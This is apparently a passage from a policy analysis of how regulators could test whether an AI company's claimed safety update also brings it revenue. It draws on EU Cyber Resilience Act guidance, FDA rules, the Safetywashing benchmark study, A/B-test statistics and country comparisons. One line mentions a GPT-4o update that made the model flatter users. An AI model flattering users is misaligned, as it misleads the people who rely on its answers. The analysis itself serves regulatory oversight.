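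Under the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March, the following changes are not substantial modifications: closing unused network ports, making a second login step compulsory if the product already offered one, and switching to a stronger encryption method that the original risk assessment covered.

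The draft's most instructive example is a program that encrypts files on the user's own device. After someone discovers a vulnerability, the maker issues a security update that removes local encryption and makes users upload all their files to the maker's servers. The update has a real security purpose, but the European Commission counts it as a substantial modification because the program has turned into a remote service. The example doesn't mention money, but the maker would end up holding all its customers' files and could charge for storage or make it hard for customers to leave. A test of function alone would therefore have caught a change with obvious commercial potential.

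Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends less on its size than on whether the original risk assessment covered it. A "remember me" button that stores login details on the device is a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't cover the theft of those details. A messaging app can add group chats without a new assessment if its maker assessed that feature at the start. A company could try to exploit this by listing every feature it might want, though it would then have to assess the risks of each one.

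The Commission adopted the non-binding guidance on 27 July 2026. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a security update may be a substantial modification under the final text if it brings new or increased risks that the maker did not foresee, for example by materially altering data flows. The encryption update would do that. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, also reads the final guidance as making risk the deciding factor, not the scope of the update.

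If an update fails the test, the maker still doesn't have to retest aspects of the product that the update left unaffected, according to Orrick. For products already on the market before the law applies, only the substantially modified part has to comply. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) lists this among the concerns that the industry group raised and the Commission addressed. An AI regulator could likewise limit a new review to what changed, which would give companies less to gain from presenting a feature as a protection.

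### Function, profit and donated software

Both sets of rules concern function and risk, not profit. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker removes a measurement from a brain monitor's display because a marketing survey found that customers didn't use it. Removing the measurement creates no new risk, so the maker goes on to the next question, and the commercial motive doesn't affect that result. Orrick explains that under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers must judge risks against the legal standard, not by their commercial strategy or costs. A regulator could use either test to find out whether an update contains anything besides protection, but not whether the protection itself increases sales.

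An American rule on donated cybersecurity technology comes closer to the commercial question. It is a crime to pay for referrals of patients on federal health programmes such as Medicare, and free software can count as payment, so a hospital that gives security software to local doctors could break the law. In 2020 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services created a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which such a gift doesn't count as an illegal payment. The technology must be necessary for effective cybersecurity and used "predominantly" for that purpose. The hospital can't make the gift conditional on referrals, or directly consider their volume or value when it decides who gets what. Doctors can't demand the software as a condition of doing business.

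"Predominantly" is looser than the FDA's "solely" because it allows some other use. That is realistic, but the rule sets no percentage, and the result can depend on whether one counts parts or financial gain. Two of the three parts of the invented chatbot update are protective, but the third, the tone, produces $200,000 of the $240,000 in monthly gains, so the update could be classed as predominantly protective or predominantly a growth feature. A regulator that used this word would do better to apply it to each part separately.

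The conditions on referrals are more useful to copy. The inspector general restricted the terms of the gift, so nobody has to measure whether the doctors sent more patients to the hospital after they got the software. The hospital can keep any resulting goodwill. An AI regulator could similarly forbid a company to reserve a protection for people who buy a more expensive plan, without working out how much the company earns from the protection.

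### Switching off parts of an AI system

How well these tests transfer to AI depends on how the company built the protection. A filter that screens messages to the model or answers to the user is separate software, so the company can switch it off, run the same messages again and compare the results. The model is the same both times, so apart from random variation in its answers, any difference comes from the filter. The extra refusals Anthropic reported for its filters are one such difference.

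If an update has several parts, the company can test them in different combinations. Suppose the chatbot company writes 1,000 test conversations with distressed users and asks clinicians to judge the replies. The age check doesn't affect this test, so there are four versions to compare.

| Version | Replies judged safe, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Old chatbot | 600 |
| With the classifier only | 800 |
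| With the warmer tone only | 620 |
| With both | 860 |

The two parts together add 260 safe replies per 1,000. Removing the classifier from the finished update loses 240 of them, and removing the tone loses 60. These losses add up to 300 rather than 260 because 40 of the safe replies need both parts and are counted twice. The company would be right that its warmer tone is partly protective. But the classifier provides most of the protection on its own, so the regulator could approve the release of the classifier immediately and send the tone to ordinary review. Until that review ended, 60 fewer replies per 1,000 would be safe. An update with ten parts would have 1,024 combinations, so a company could test only some of the combinations for large updates.

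Comparing answers doesn't show what a filter does in the background. A classifier that detects distress also produces a list of distressed users, and a growth team could use that list to choose who gets a friendly message inviting them back, without changing the chatbot's replies. The Commission's concern with altered data flows is relevant because a regulator should find out where a filter's results go and who can use them, as well as what the filter blocks.

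Retraining is much harder to isolate. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and further training can shift all of them at once, so the protective part can't be switched on or off separately. The FDA warns that a change to ordinary software is more likely to have unintended effects if the code wasn't planned as separate modules with clear boundaries. A language model is close to the extreme case of such software. The FDA adds that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need clearance even if the maker claims the same performance as before.

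The closest a developer can come to switching off the protective part of an update is to train a second model without the safety examples and keep everything else the same. The difference between the two models is then roughly the effect of those examples, though two runs also differ a little by chance. A company could afford this for a short round of fine-tuning, but perhaps not for a very large run. The method also fails when the same data teaches both safety and usefulness, as the human rankings used to train InstructGPT did. Some developers fine-tune a small add-on set of weights that they can later remove, but while it is attached it can still affect answers on any subject.

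Testing each part of an update separately is not enough, as the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users showed. A sensible minimum would be to assess changes both individually and together, as the FDA does.

Favouring changes that a company can switch off would push companies towards filters, even where retraining would protect users better. A model that has learned not to encourage self-harm may be safer than one that needs constant, careful screening, but the filter would pass review faster because it is easier to check. A regulator could reduce this bias by giving protective retraining a shorter review than ordinary retraining.

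### Comparing general capability before and after

If nobody can separate the protection from the rest of the model, the regulator can still check whether the model has become more capable in general. An update meant to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm probably contains other changes if it also makes the chatbot much better at maths.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a method that can help with this. They were concerned that AI developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. To find out how easy that would be, they checked whether the models that do well on safety benchmarks, or standard tests, are simply the more capable models. They worked in three steps:

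1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most between models. This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models, so they used it as a capability score.
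3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the orders match exactly and around zero if they are unrelated.

Scores on two well-known tests of alignment (how well a system follows its operators' goals) correlate strongly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. A company that reports a higher MT-Bench score has therefore shown little about safety, because it might have got the same result by training a larger model.

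Ren and colleagues compared different models, not one model before and after an update, but a regulator could adapt the method. It would keep the weights from a reference group of models and calculate:

change in capability score = sum over all tests of weight × (new score − old score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation here is of the reference models' scores on the test. Suppose there are 12 equally weighted tests, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The squares of the weights must add up to one, so each weight is about 0.29. If the update raises every score by 2 points, the capability score goes up by 12 × 0.29 × 0.2, or about 0.7. In the study, the gap between the versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters was about 3.5, so the update's gain would be about a fifth of that gap.

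A rise of 2 points on one test could easily be luck. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error is about 1.3 points, or about 1.8 for the difference between two independent results. Similar rises on all 12 tests would be much harder to dismiss as luck. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only about 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. It also found that many benchmarks did not clearly define what they were meant to measure, which is a particular problem for an idea as vague as harmlessness.

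Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety test good. A test that gave random scores would have a very low correlation. A safety gain can also be real when the test correlates highly with capability. More capable models may cause fewer accidents, which benefits users whatever the reason, so a regulator that ignored every safety test linked to capability would miss some real protection. Leading models now score near the top on most of the 12 capability tests, so an update could add a lot of capability without moving the scores much. The regulator would need harder tests and a newer reference group.

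### Why capability is a poor guide to revenue

Even a perfect capability test would be a poor substitute for measuring revenue. Capability can rise without increasing revenue, as OpenAI's worries about GPT-5 suggest. People who use a chatbot for recipes won't notice that it got better at physics, and the better model may cost more to run. Revenue can also rise when capability doesn't, for example when a company shows more advertisements, as Character.AI did.

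The Chatbot Arena correlation of 62.1% implies that differences in capability account for about 39% (0.621 squared) of the variation in how the models rank with voters. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from a few dozen models at most. A vote also records only which of two answers someone preferred, not whether they would pay for a subscription.

A clear rise in capability scores is therefore a good reason to send an update to ordinary review when the company describes it as purely protective. But if the scores don't rise, that is no evidence that the company won't profit. The warmer tone could earn $200,000 a month without changing any maths or science score.

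## Measuring usage and revenue with randomised experiments

The most direct way to find out whether an update raises usage or revenue is to give it to some users, withhold it from others and compare the two groups. Large AI companies already run such experiments for their own purposes. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta ran them on the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each new model, Meta typically gave 10% of its traffic the new version and another 10% the current one, then compared them over a week. Seven of the eight models it tested this way after launch raised engagement. At least the biggest companies therefore know how to produce the kind of evidence a regulator would be asking for.

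For a single user, the effect of an update is the difference between what they would do with it and what they would do without it. If Y(1) is what a user would spend next month with the update and Y(0) is what they would spend without it, then:

average effect = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] over all users

Nobody can observe both numbers for the same person. Each person's spending last month is an unreliable substitute for Y(0) because people's habits change even without an update. Data in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) show that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task as time passes, so a before-and-after comparison could show a gain even if the update had no effect.

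Random assignment solves this problem. If chance alone decides who gets the update, the two groups will be alike on average in age, income, habits and everything else, measured or not. The control group's average spending is then a fair estimate of what the other group would have spent without the update. The estimate can still be off by chance, but less so as the groups get larger. The method also assumes that the update has no effect on the control group, which fails if, for example, publicity about it attracts people to both versions.

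### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A company that wants lighter treatment will be tempted to report that its experiment found "no statistically significant difference" in revenue. That means only that chance could plausibly explain the difference between the groups. It doesn't rule out a large gain, and the smaller the experiment, the larger the gain it can miss.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a field study in which 45 people used a tool that warns chatbot users about flattery, overconfidence and similar risks. A study of that size can show what people think of the warnings. But if a company tested an update by splitting 45 people into two groups and comparing their usage, and the standard deviation of usage was about equal to the average, the standard error would be about 30% of average usage. The standard error measures the typical size of a chance difference between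 the groups. Even if the update raised usage by half, the company would more often than not find no significant difference.

Even a big company's experiment can miss a large change in revenue. Pokharna, Jeunen and colleagues studied spending on virtual gifts at ShareChat, an Indian social media company, in *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (2026). With 10% of traffic in the experiment, a simple comparison could reliably detect only effects of at least about 136% of average spending, so ShareChat could have doubled its gift revenue and truthfully reported no significant difference.

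Gains too small to detect individually can add up. Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, ran eight rounds of experiments on the chatbot's standing instructions, each lasting about 48 hours, and adopted a new version in seven of them. According to Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, only two of those seven gains were convincing on their own, yet together the changes raised next-day return visits by about 13%. That figure is corrected for the chance that the chosen versions did well partly by luck. Slingshot was openly trying to raise retention, but a company that called the same changes protective could have reported no significant difference for five of the seven.

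The regulator should instead put the burden of proof on the company. It should start by assuming that the gain is at least as large as the margin, and accept the company's claim only if the data contradict that assumption. In symbols, with δ as the margin:

- starting assumption: true gain ≥ δ
- company's claim: true gain < δ
- accept the claim only if: estimated gain + 1.645 × standard error < δ

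The left side of the last line is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. If the true gain equals or exceeds the margin, the regulator will wrongly accept the claim at most 5% of the time.

Spotify uses this test in the opposite direction. As Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) explain in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, a team may have to show that a new feature doesn't reduce podcast listening, for example, by more than a set amount before releasing it. The regulator would use the same mathematics to look for hidden gains instead of hidden losses.

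Here are four invented results, judged against a margin of 1%.

| Estimated gain | Standard error | Upper bound | Significant gain? | Passes the 1% margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2.0% | 3.6% | No | No |
| 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.96% | No | Yes |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.66% | Yes | Yes |
| 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.9% | Yes | No |

The company in the first row may have made no money from its update, but its experiment was too small to show that. The company in the third row passes despite a proven gain because the gain is below the margin. A regulator that objects to this should choose a smaller margin. The main advantage of this test is that it gives companies an incentive to run large, precise experiments, since they must show that any gain is below the margin. If they only had to avoid a significant result, they would do best with a small, careless experiment.

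### How many users a test needs

The size of the experiment depends on how much users differ from one another, which statisticians measure with the standard deviation, σ. With n users in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is σ√(2/n). The regulator also has to choose two probabilities. One is α, the chance of accepting a company's claim when the true gain equals the margin. The other is the power, 1 − β, which is the chance that a company passes when its update truly has no effect. For both to hold, the margin must be (z₁₋α + z₁₋β) standard errors wide, where the z values come from the normal distribution. Solving for n gives:

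n = 2σ²(z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / δ²

If α is 5% and the power is 80%, the z values are 1.645 and 0.842, and n is about 12.4 × (σ/δ)². Halving the margin or doubling the standard deviation therefore quadruples the number of users needed.

| Outcome | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Users per group, 1% margin | Users per group, 5% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical usage measure | 1 | 124,000 | 4,900 |
| Flat subscription that one user in 12 pays | 3.3 | 1.4 million | 54,000 |
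| Typical retail spending | 10 | 12.4 million | 495,000 |

The middle row resembles ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports about 1.2 billion weekly users and just over 100 million paying subscribers, so about one user in 12 pays. If a share p of users pays the same price and the rest pay nothing, the standard deviation of revenue per user is √((1 − p)/p) times the mean, or about 3.3 times (√11) when p is 1/12. ChatGPT has several prices, so its ratio of standard deviation to mean is probably higher.

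The bottom row comes from advertising. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments with large American retailers and financial firms. In a representative retail campaign, people spent $7 on average, with a standard deviation of $75 because most bought nothing and a few bought a lot. To earn a 25% return, the campaign had to raise spending by 35 cents per person, or 5%. An experiment on two million people would have about a 95% chance of detecting that increase, but one on 200,000 people would fail to detect it 74% of the time. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, the version published in 2015, reports that the median confidence interval for a campaign's return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

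An AI company with flat subscriptions will have steadier revenue than a shop. But many AI companies also charge business customers by usage or sell advertising, and those revenues may be at least as uneven as a shop's. *Beyond Basic A/B testing* (2025) notes that revenue measures almost always combine many zeros with a few very large values. At ShareChat, an extreme case, the top 0.01% of users account for most of the variance. Each of its experiments had more than a million users. If each group had 500,000, a smallest detectable effect of 136% implies a standard deviation more than 200 times the mean, and a 1% margin would require about seven billion users per group. The formula also assumes that chance differences follow a normal distribution, which became a good approximation for ShareChat's gift revenue only when the experiment covered at least half of all traffic.

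A company whose update has a small, permissible effect needs even more users than one whose update has no effect, because the true gain is closer to the margin. If the invented chatbot company's $10 million a month comes from one user in 12 paying $20, it has 500,000 subscribers and six million users in total. That is enough to show that a change with no effect is under a 1% margin, which takes 1.4 million users per group. But the distress classifier raises revenue by 0.4%. Even if all of that showed up in the experiment, the company would need about 3.8 million users per group, and it doesn't have enough users for two groups of that size. If it put every user in the experiment, it would have about a 72% chance of passing, even though the true gain is under the margin. Most smaller companies couldn't realistically test revenue against a 1% margin, though they could often test usage.

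Past spending predicts future spending, so a company can reduce the number of users needed by subtracting the predicted part of each user's spending and comparing what is left. At ShareChat this adjustment cut the variance by about 48%, and by the formula above the number of users needed would fall by the same proportion. Pokharna and colleagues also calculated the effect separately for the heaviest spenders and everyone else, then weighted each result by that group's share of all users. Together the two steps cut the variance by more than 99% and lowered the smallest detectable effect to about 10%.

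That is a large improvement, though 10% is still well above any margin discussed here. Pokharna and colleagues also warn that the adjusted measure is relatively insensitive to gains that come only from the heaviest spenders, and they advise against using it for features aimed at those users. A company could choose it to hide such gains from the regulator. ShareChat shows its teams the adjusted and unadjusted results side by side so that they can notice when the two disagree, and a regulator should ask for both too.

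Running the experiment for longer is a poor substitute for adding users. If each extra day brought independent information, an experiment four times as long would have a confidence interval half as wide. But at YouTube the interval often narrows much more slowly than that, according to *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024). A likely reason is that each person's behaviour changes little from week to week, so another week of data on the same people adds little new information.

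### Which measures to use

The result of an experiment can depend on how usage is measured. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a three-week experiment that compared a retrained AI assistant with the version then in use, on about 6,700 users per group. The new version raised the share of users who returned after a day by 2.2 percentage points and the share who returned after a week by 2.6 points, but total active minutes did not change. A company that reported only minutes could have claimed no benefit, even though more users were returning.

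Even the result for minutes is weaker than it appears. If the standard deviation of minutes across users is about equal to the mean, groups of 6,700 give a standard error of about 1.7%. An estimate of exactly zero would then have an upper bound of about 2.8%, and so would fail a test with a 1% margin.

Averages that leave out inactive people can also move in the opposite direction to total use. Meta's two measures were breadth, meaning how regularly people in a group engaged at all, and depth, meaning how much they engaged if they did so at least once. Suppose an age check applies to 100 people, half of whom chat for 10 minutes a day and half for 50. If all the light users give up at the age check, depth rises from 30 minutes to 50, although total use falls by a sixth. Conversely, an update that attracts many new light users reduces depth while total use grows, so a company that reported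 only depth would pass when it should not. A regulator can avoid both mistakes by dividing total usage or revenue by the number of people assigned to the group, including those who left.

The safest rule is to name several measures in advance, such as return visits, minutes and revenue, and require the company to pass on all of them. Schultzberg and colleagues show that adding measures in this way doesn't increase the risk of a wrongful pass. If the true gain on even one measure exceeds the margin, the company can only pass that measure by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time however many others there are.

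However, honest companies will fail more often if they must pass several tests. If an update has no effect and each of five independent tests has 80% power, the chance of passing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten tests it is under 11%. Dividing the 20% risk of failure between the five tests, so that each has 96% power, solves this but requires more users. For a typical usage measure with a 1% margin, the number rises from 124,000 to about 231,000 per group. Real usage measures tend to move together, which makes the problem less severe than it is with independent tests, but a regulator that keeps adding measures will still reject many harmless updates.

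### Gains from a small group of users

Average revenue can barely change even when an update produces a large gain in a small group. If an update raises spending by 20% among the 2% of users who are teachers, and they normally spend as much as everyone else, average revenue rises by only 0.4%. A regulator concerned about total revenue could reasonably ignore that, but one concerned about market power might not, because a company could use such updates to take over the market for school chatbots.

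Checking a subgroup requires as many people from that subgroup as the formula gives for a whole experiment. For a subgroup that contains 5% of users, a usage test with a 1% margin needs about 2.5 million users per group overall. If the regulator looks for significant gains in 20 independent subgroups, it also has about a 64% chance of finding at least one by luck when the update did nothing. It would do better to choose in advance one or two subgroups that have a plausible reason to spend more, such as verified adults after an age check, or the heaviest spenders.

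Some updates affect only a small group of users. If the distress classifier reacts to 1% of users, the other 99% have the same experience with or without the update and add only noise. For overall usage to rise by 1%, the affected users would have to double their usage, assuming they started near the average. A company could rule that out with a few dozen affected users in each group instead of 124,000 users. To find the matching users in the control group, though, it would have to run the classifier silently on their conversations. The company would then know that particular users were in distress while deliberately not showing them the helpline.

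### Effects that change over time

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that typical online experiments last from three days to three months. Published surveys suggest that two weeks or less is most common. The companies care about results over a quarter or a year, so they extrapolate from the experiments.

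According to the experts, an effect rarely changes direction between the short and long run. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months 95% of the time. The size of an effect changes more often. People try a new feature because it is new, then lose interest. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. A company with these results could fail an early test against a 5% margin and pass a later one.

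Other effects grow over time. On social media, a change to what people see can take about a month to reach half of its final effect on daily users. If the remaining gap halves every month, a two-week experiment captures about 29% of the final effect, so a true gain of 2% would look like 0.6%. Subscriptions add more delay, since someone on a monthly plan may not decide whether to cancel until the next payment.

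Changes to content quality are among the few whose effect on usage the experts expect to reverse over time, which is a problem for regulators because many protective changes are of this kind. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group without the change. Facebook did the opposite, removing some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

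These are only a few cases, and the experts think that published work exaggerates how common reversals are because they make interesting reading. The cases concern feeds and videos, but Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbots may pose a similar problem. If they do, short experiments will tend to understate the commercial benefit of protective changes. That matters less under a rule that forbids only separate gains, since the gain is safety-derived when people come back to a product because it has become less trashy or less harmful. Under a rule that forbids any gain, YouTube would have passed at three weeks but might have failed at three months.

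Companies predict long-run effects from short-run data to avoid waiting. The simplest prediction is that next year's effect on return visits will equal this week's, perhaps multiplied by a constant, and the experts say this is often hard to improve on. More elaborate methods combine several early signals. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) proposes predicting the long-run effect of a new experiment from its early results and a large collection of completed experiments.

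A regulator should be cautious about accepting such predictions as proof. They work best for changes similar to those in the store of past experiments, and few companies have run many long experiments on safety changes. Companies also tend to stop experiments with very large effects early, so the store contains too few of these. A prediction can have a much narrower confidence interval than a direct measurement because the interval leaves out the risk that the prediction method is wrong. In a test against a margin, an interval that is too narrow lets companies pass when they should not. At Pandora, a music service, a 21-month experiment on advertising let researchers check several methods that relied on ordinary user data instead of random assignment. The methods were often biased, and some got the direction of the effect wrong.

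### Holdback groups

Instead of predicting a repair's commercial effect, a company can release the repair to nearly all users immediately, keep a holdback group on the old version, and measure the effect over months or years. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) reports that online companies often keep a group of users who never get new features, and Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that have tested single features for three months or longer.

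When the other group is very large, a holdback group needs only about half as many people as the formula gives for each of two equal groups, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. For a typical usage measure and a 1% margin, that is about 62,000 people, or roughly 1% of the invented company's six million users. For subscription revenue, the company would have to hold back about 780,000 people, or 13%, which is much harder to justify.

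Withholding a single update from the holdback group shows the effect of that update, but withholding every update for a year shows only their combined effect, not which one earned the money. A regulator could still use a year-long holdback to detect the earlier series of ten 0.9% updates, because the group's revenue would fall about 9% behind.

Long holdbacks burden the company, which has to keep an old version running and forgo the benefits of the new one for some users. They also become less representative as people leave, so the company has to keep assigning a share of new users to the old version. A regulator might therefore require long holdbacks only for a sample of updates and use the results to check whether short experiments are reliable enough for the rest.

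### Leaving a control group without protection

The strongest reason not to run these experiments is that some people in the control group may suffer harm that the protection would have prevented. Medical researchers usually justify a control group by uncertainty about which treatment is better. Here the company already believes that the protection works, and users would bear a risk so that a regulator could learn how the protection affects the company's revenue.

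Slingshot AI responds to this objection with a policy against keeping users on a version of Ash that it strongly believes to be worse. It therefore has no long-term holdback group and has to add up the results of its short experiments instead. Clinical experts review every new version before users see it, and the company rejects any version that does worse on its safety checks. It also monitors the experiments as they run and automatically reverts to the earlier version if safety deteriorates. Facebook, by contrast, left some users without its full quality rules for two years, which is easier to defend for clickbait than it would be for conversations about suicide.

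The size of the risk depends on the design. Suppose that each week, the protection would make a serious difference to one user in 10,000.

| Design | People without the protection | Serious cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Usage, 5% margin, one week | 4,900 | About 0.5 |
| Usage, 1% margin, one week | 124,000 | About 12 |
| Retail-like revenue, 1% margin, one week | 12.4 million | About 1,240 |
| Usage, 1% margin, two-year holdback | 62,000 | About 645 |

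If a regulator requires a very small margin to keep companies honest, more people have to go without the protection. In this example, it is hard to see how detecting a 1% gain in revenue could be worth more than a thousand missed cases.

One way to reduce the risk is to keep the experiment short, as suggested in the table, though a short experiment misses effects that take months to appear. Another is to use a staged rollout. If a company can't give everyone the update at once, because it lacks computing capacity or wants to watch for bugs, it can choose at random who gets it first, so nobody waits longer because of the experiment. This works well when the delay is real, but companies can often release software to everyone within days, and a regulator shouldn't encourage them to invent a delay.

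A company can also give everyone some protection and vary its strength. For instance, half the users could get a classifier that offers the helpline at the first sign of distress, and the other half one that waits for a clearer sign. If the stronger setting brings in no more revenue than the weaker one, the protection probably isn't a source of profit. But this conclusion depends on an assumption about what would happen with no protection. If the weaker setting has half the effect of the stronger one, the company has to double the measured difference to estimate the full effect. This also doubles the standard error, so the company needs four times as many users for the same precision. Some users still get weaker protection than the company could have offered.

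Where possible, the best solution is to give both groups the full protection and withhold only the extras. The chatbot company would give everyone the classifier and the age check, and randomly choose who gets the warmer tone. The comparison then directly measures the separate gain, the one a regulator has most reason to care about. This carries some risk because the tone turned out to be slightly protective in the earlier example, but users without it would be no worse off than if the tone were waiting for ordinary review.

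This design doesn't work for a retrained model whose protective and commercial parts nobody can separate. It also can't show whether the protection itself makes money, so a regulator that forbids every kind of gain would still want an unprotected control group. A short experiment with a few thousand people may be acceptable for a minor protection, but not for a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons, because someone in the control group could use those instructions to kill people outside the experiment. In that case the company should give everyone the filter, and the regulator should do without an estimate of what the filter earns.

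## Benefits that a user experiment cannot detect

A randomised experiment cannot detect a gain that reaches both groups, or one that does not come from users' accounts. For protective changes, these may be the larger gains, because schools, insurers and regulators mostly care whether the company has a protection.

If a newspaper praises the invented chatbot for its distress classifier, readers in the control group will think better of the company too. A school district that requires such a classifier pays under a single contract, which isn't assigned to either group. If an insurer lowers the company's premium, or a court dismisses a claim because the company took reasonable care, the company's costs change but its usage doesn't. Harm to a rival is also hard to detect, because customers who leave the rival arrive as new users and the experiment randomly assigns half of them to each group.

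Permission to enter a market is the extreme case. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later with several changes, including a question about age. Those changes gave OpenAI back the whole Italian market, but if it had then run an experiment showing the age question to only half its Italian users, it would probably have measured a small loss.

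Suppose the invented company gives its classifier to half its users. Good publicity raises spending by 3% in both halves, and a school contract brings in another $200,000 a month.

| Monthly revenue | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the classifier | $5.00 million | $5.15 million |
| Users without it | $5.00 million | $5.15 million |
| School contract | 0 | $0.20 million |
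| Total | $10.00 million | $10.50 million |

The difference between the groups is zero, so a large enough experiment would put the company under a 1% margin. Total revenue has risen by 5%. For an average user, the full effect has two parts:

full effect = [spending with the classifier − spending without it, after launch] + [spending without it after launch − spending without it had there been no launch]

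The experiment can estimate the first bracket but not the second, because it only observes people after the company has launched the change. A holdback group has the same problem, since its members see the same news coverage as everyone else. Neither bracket includes the contract or the insurance premium, so someone has to add them separately.

### Comparing countries, ages and contracts

To estimate the second bracket, the regulator needs a place where the company hasn't launched. If the company launches country by country, the regulator can use the countries it hasn't reached yet as the comparison. The usual calculation, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison country from the change in the launch country.

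Say the company launches the change in Spain but not yet in Portugal. Monthly revenue in Spain rises from $1 million to $1.09 million, or 9%, and in Portugal from $500,000 to $530,000, or 6%. The estimated effect is 3% of Spain's original revenue, or $30,000 a month. An analyst who subtracted dollars instead of percentages would get $60,000. The first calculation assumes that without the launch Spain would have grown by the same percentage as Portugal, and the second assumes it would have grown by the same dollar amount. Nobody can observe how Spain would have grown, so the regulator should fix the calculation in advance, or the company will pick the one that gives the smaller number.

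The method assumes the two countries would otherwise have grown alike. Similar growth in earlier months makes this more believable but doesn't prove it. The company may also launch first where sales are already slowing, which would hide a gain, so it's better to choose the launch order at random. Millions of users don't help much, because a rival's price cut in Portugal affects all users there at once. With many launches, the analyst should compare each new country only with countries still waiting for the change. A country that launched three months ago may still be gaining from its own launch, which would make the next country's gain look too small.

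If no single country resembles Spain, the analyst can build a synthetic comparison market, which is a weighted average of several countries, such as 50% Portugal, 30% Italy and 20% France. The weights are chosen to match Spain's revenue before the launch. To see whether a later gap could be due to chance, the analyst repeats the exercise for each country where the change didn't launch. With 19 such countries, Spain would show the largest of the 20 gaps by chance one time in 20, so even the best possible result only just meets the usual 5% standard.

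Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) uses both methods to study Italy's ChatGPT ban. It compares the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, and finds that Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. A synthetic comparison shows that Italians also increased their use of tools to bypass the block. The study measures programmers' output, but a regulator with a company's sales by country could use the same methods to measure revenue. Workarounds would weaken that comparison, because it is clean only if people in one country can't get the other country's version. News crosses borders even more easily, and if praise for the classifier in Spain also raises sales in Portugal, the calculation subtracts that part of the gain.

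An age limit also allows a comparison between users just under 18 and users just over 18, known as a regression discontinuity design. The two groups should be much alike apart from the restrictions, so a sudden jump in usage at 18 is probably an effect of the restrictions. But people lie about their age, and 18-year-olds also leave school and get bank cards, which could change their usage too. Where a model estimates age, as OpenAI's does, the analyst can instead compare users just above and just below the score at which the restrictions begin, because the score is harder to manipulate than a date of birth. The result applies only to users near the cutoff, so a regulator may learn little from it about 13-year-olds. The comparison also misses gains common to both groups, such as a better reputation with parents. Unlike an experiment, it doesn't require anyone to lose a protection.

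For business customers, the best evidence may be in the contract files. Suppose the chatbot company wins a school tender by 82 points to 79, and the scoring sheet shows that four of its points were for the classifier. Without them it would have lost, so the contract is a safety-derived gain. This assumes that the rival's bid would have been the same and that the company wouldn't have made up the points by cutting its price. An insurer's quotes with and without a safeguard give a similar comparison for premiums. Neither kind of record covers customers who chose the product because they had heard it was safe.

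### Apple's App Tracking Transparency

Competition authorities have examined protective measures that may have helped a company by hurting others. One is Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT). Since April 2021, Apple has required apps on iPhones and iPads to show a window that Apple designed before they track a user across other companies' apps and websites. If the user agrees, the app can read an identifier that advertisers use to recognise the device. Apple's own advertising uses data from Apple's services instead of the identifier, and Apple asks for consent to that in a different window.

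Apple could have tested its tracking permission window on half of its users and learned how many refuse. That experiment would not have shown whether advertisers moved their budgets to Apple, or whether apps that lost advertising income began charging users, which often earns Apple a commission.

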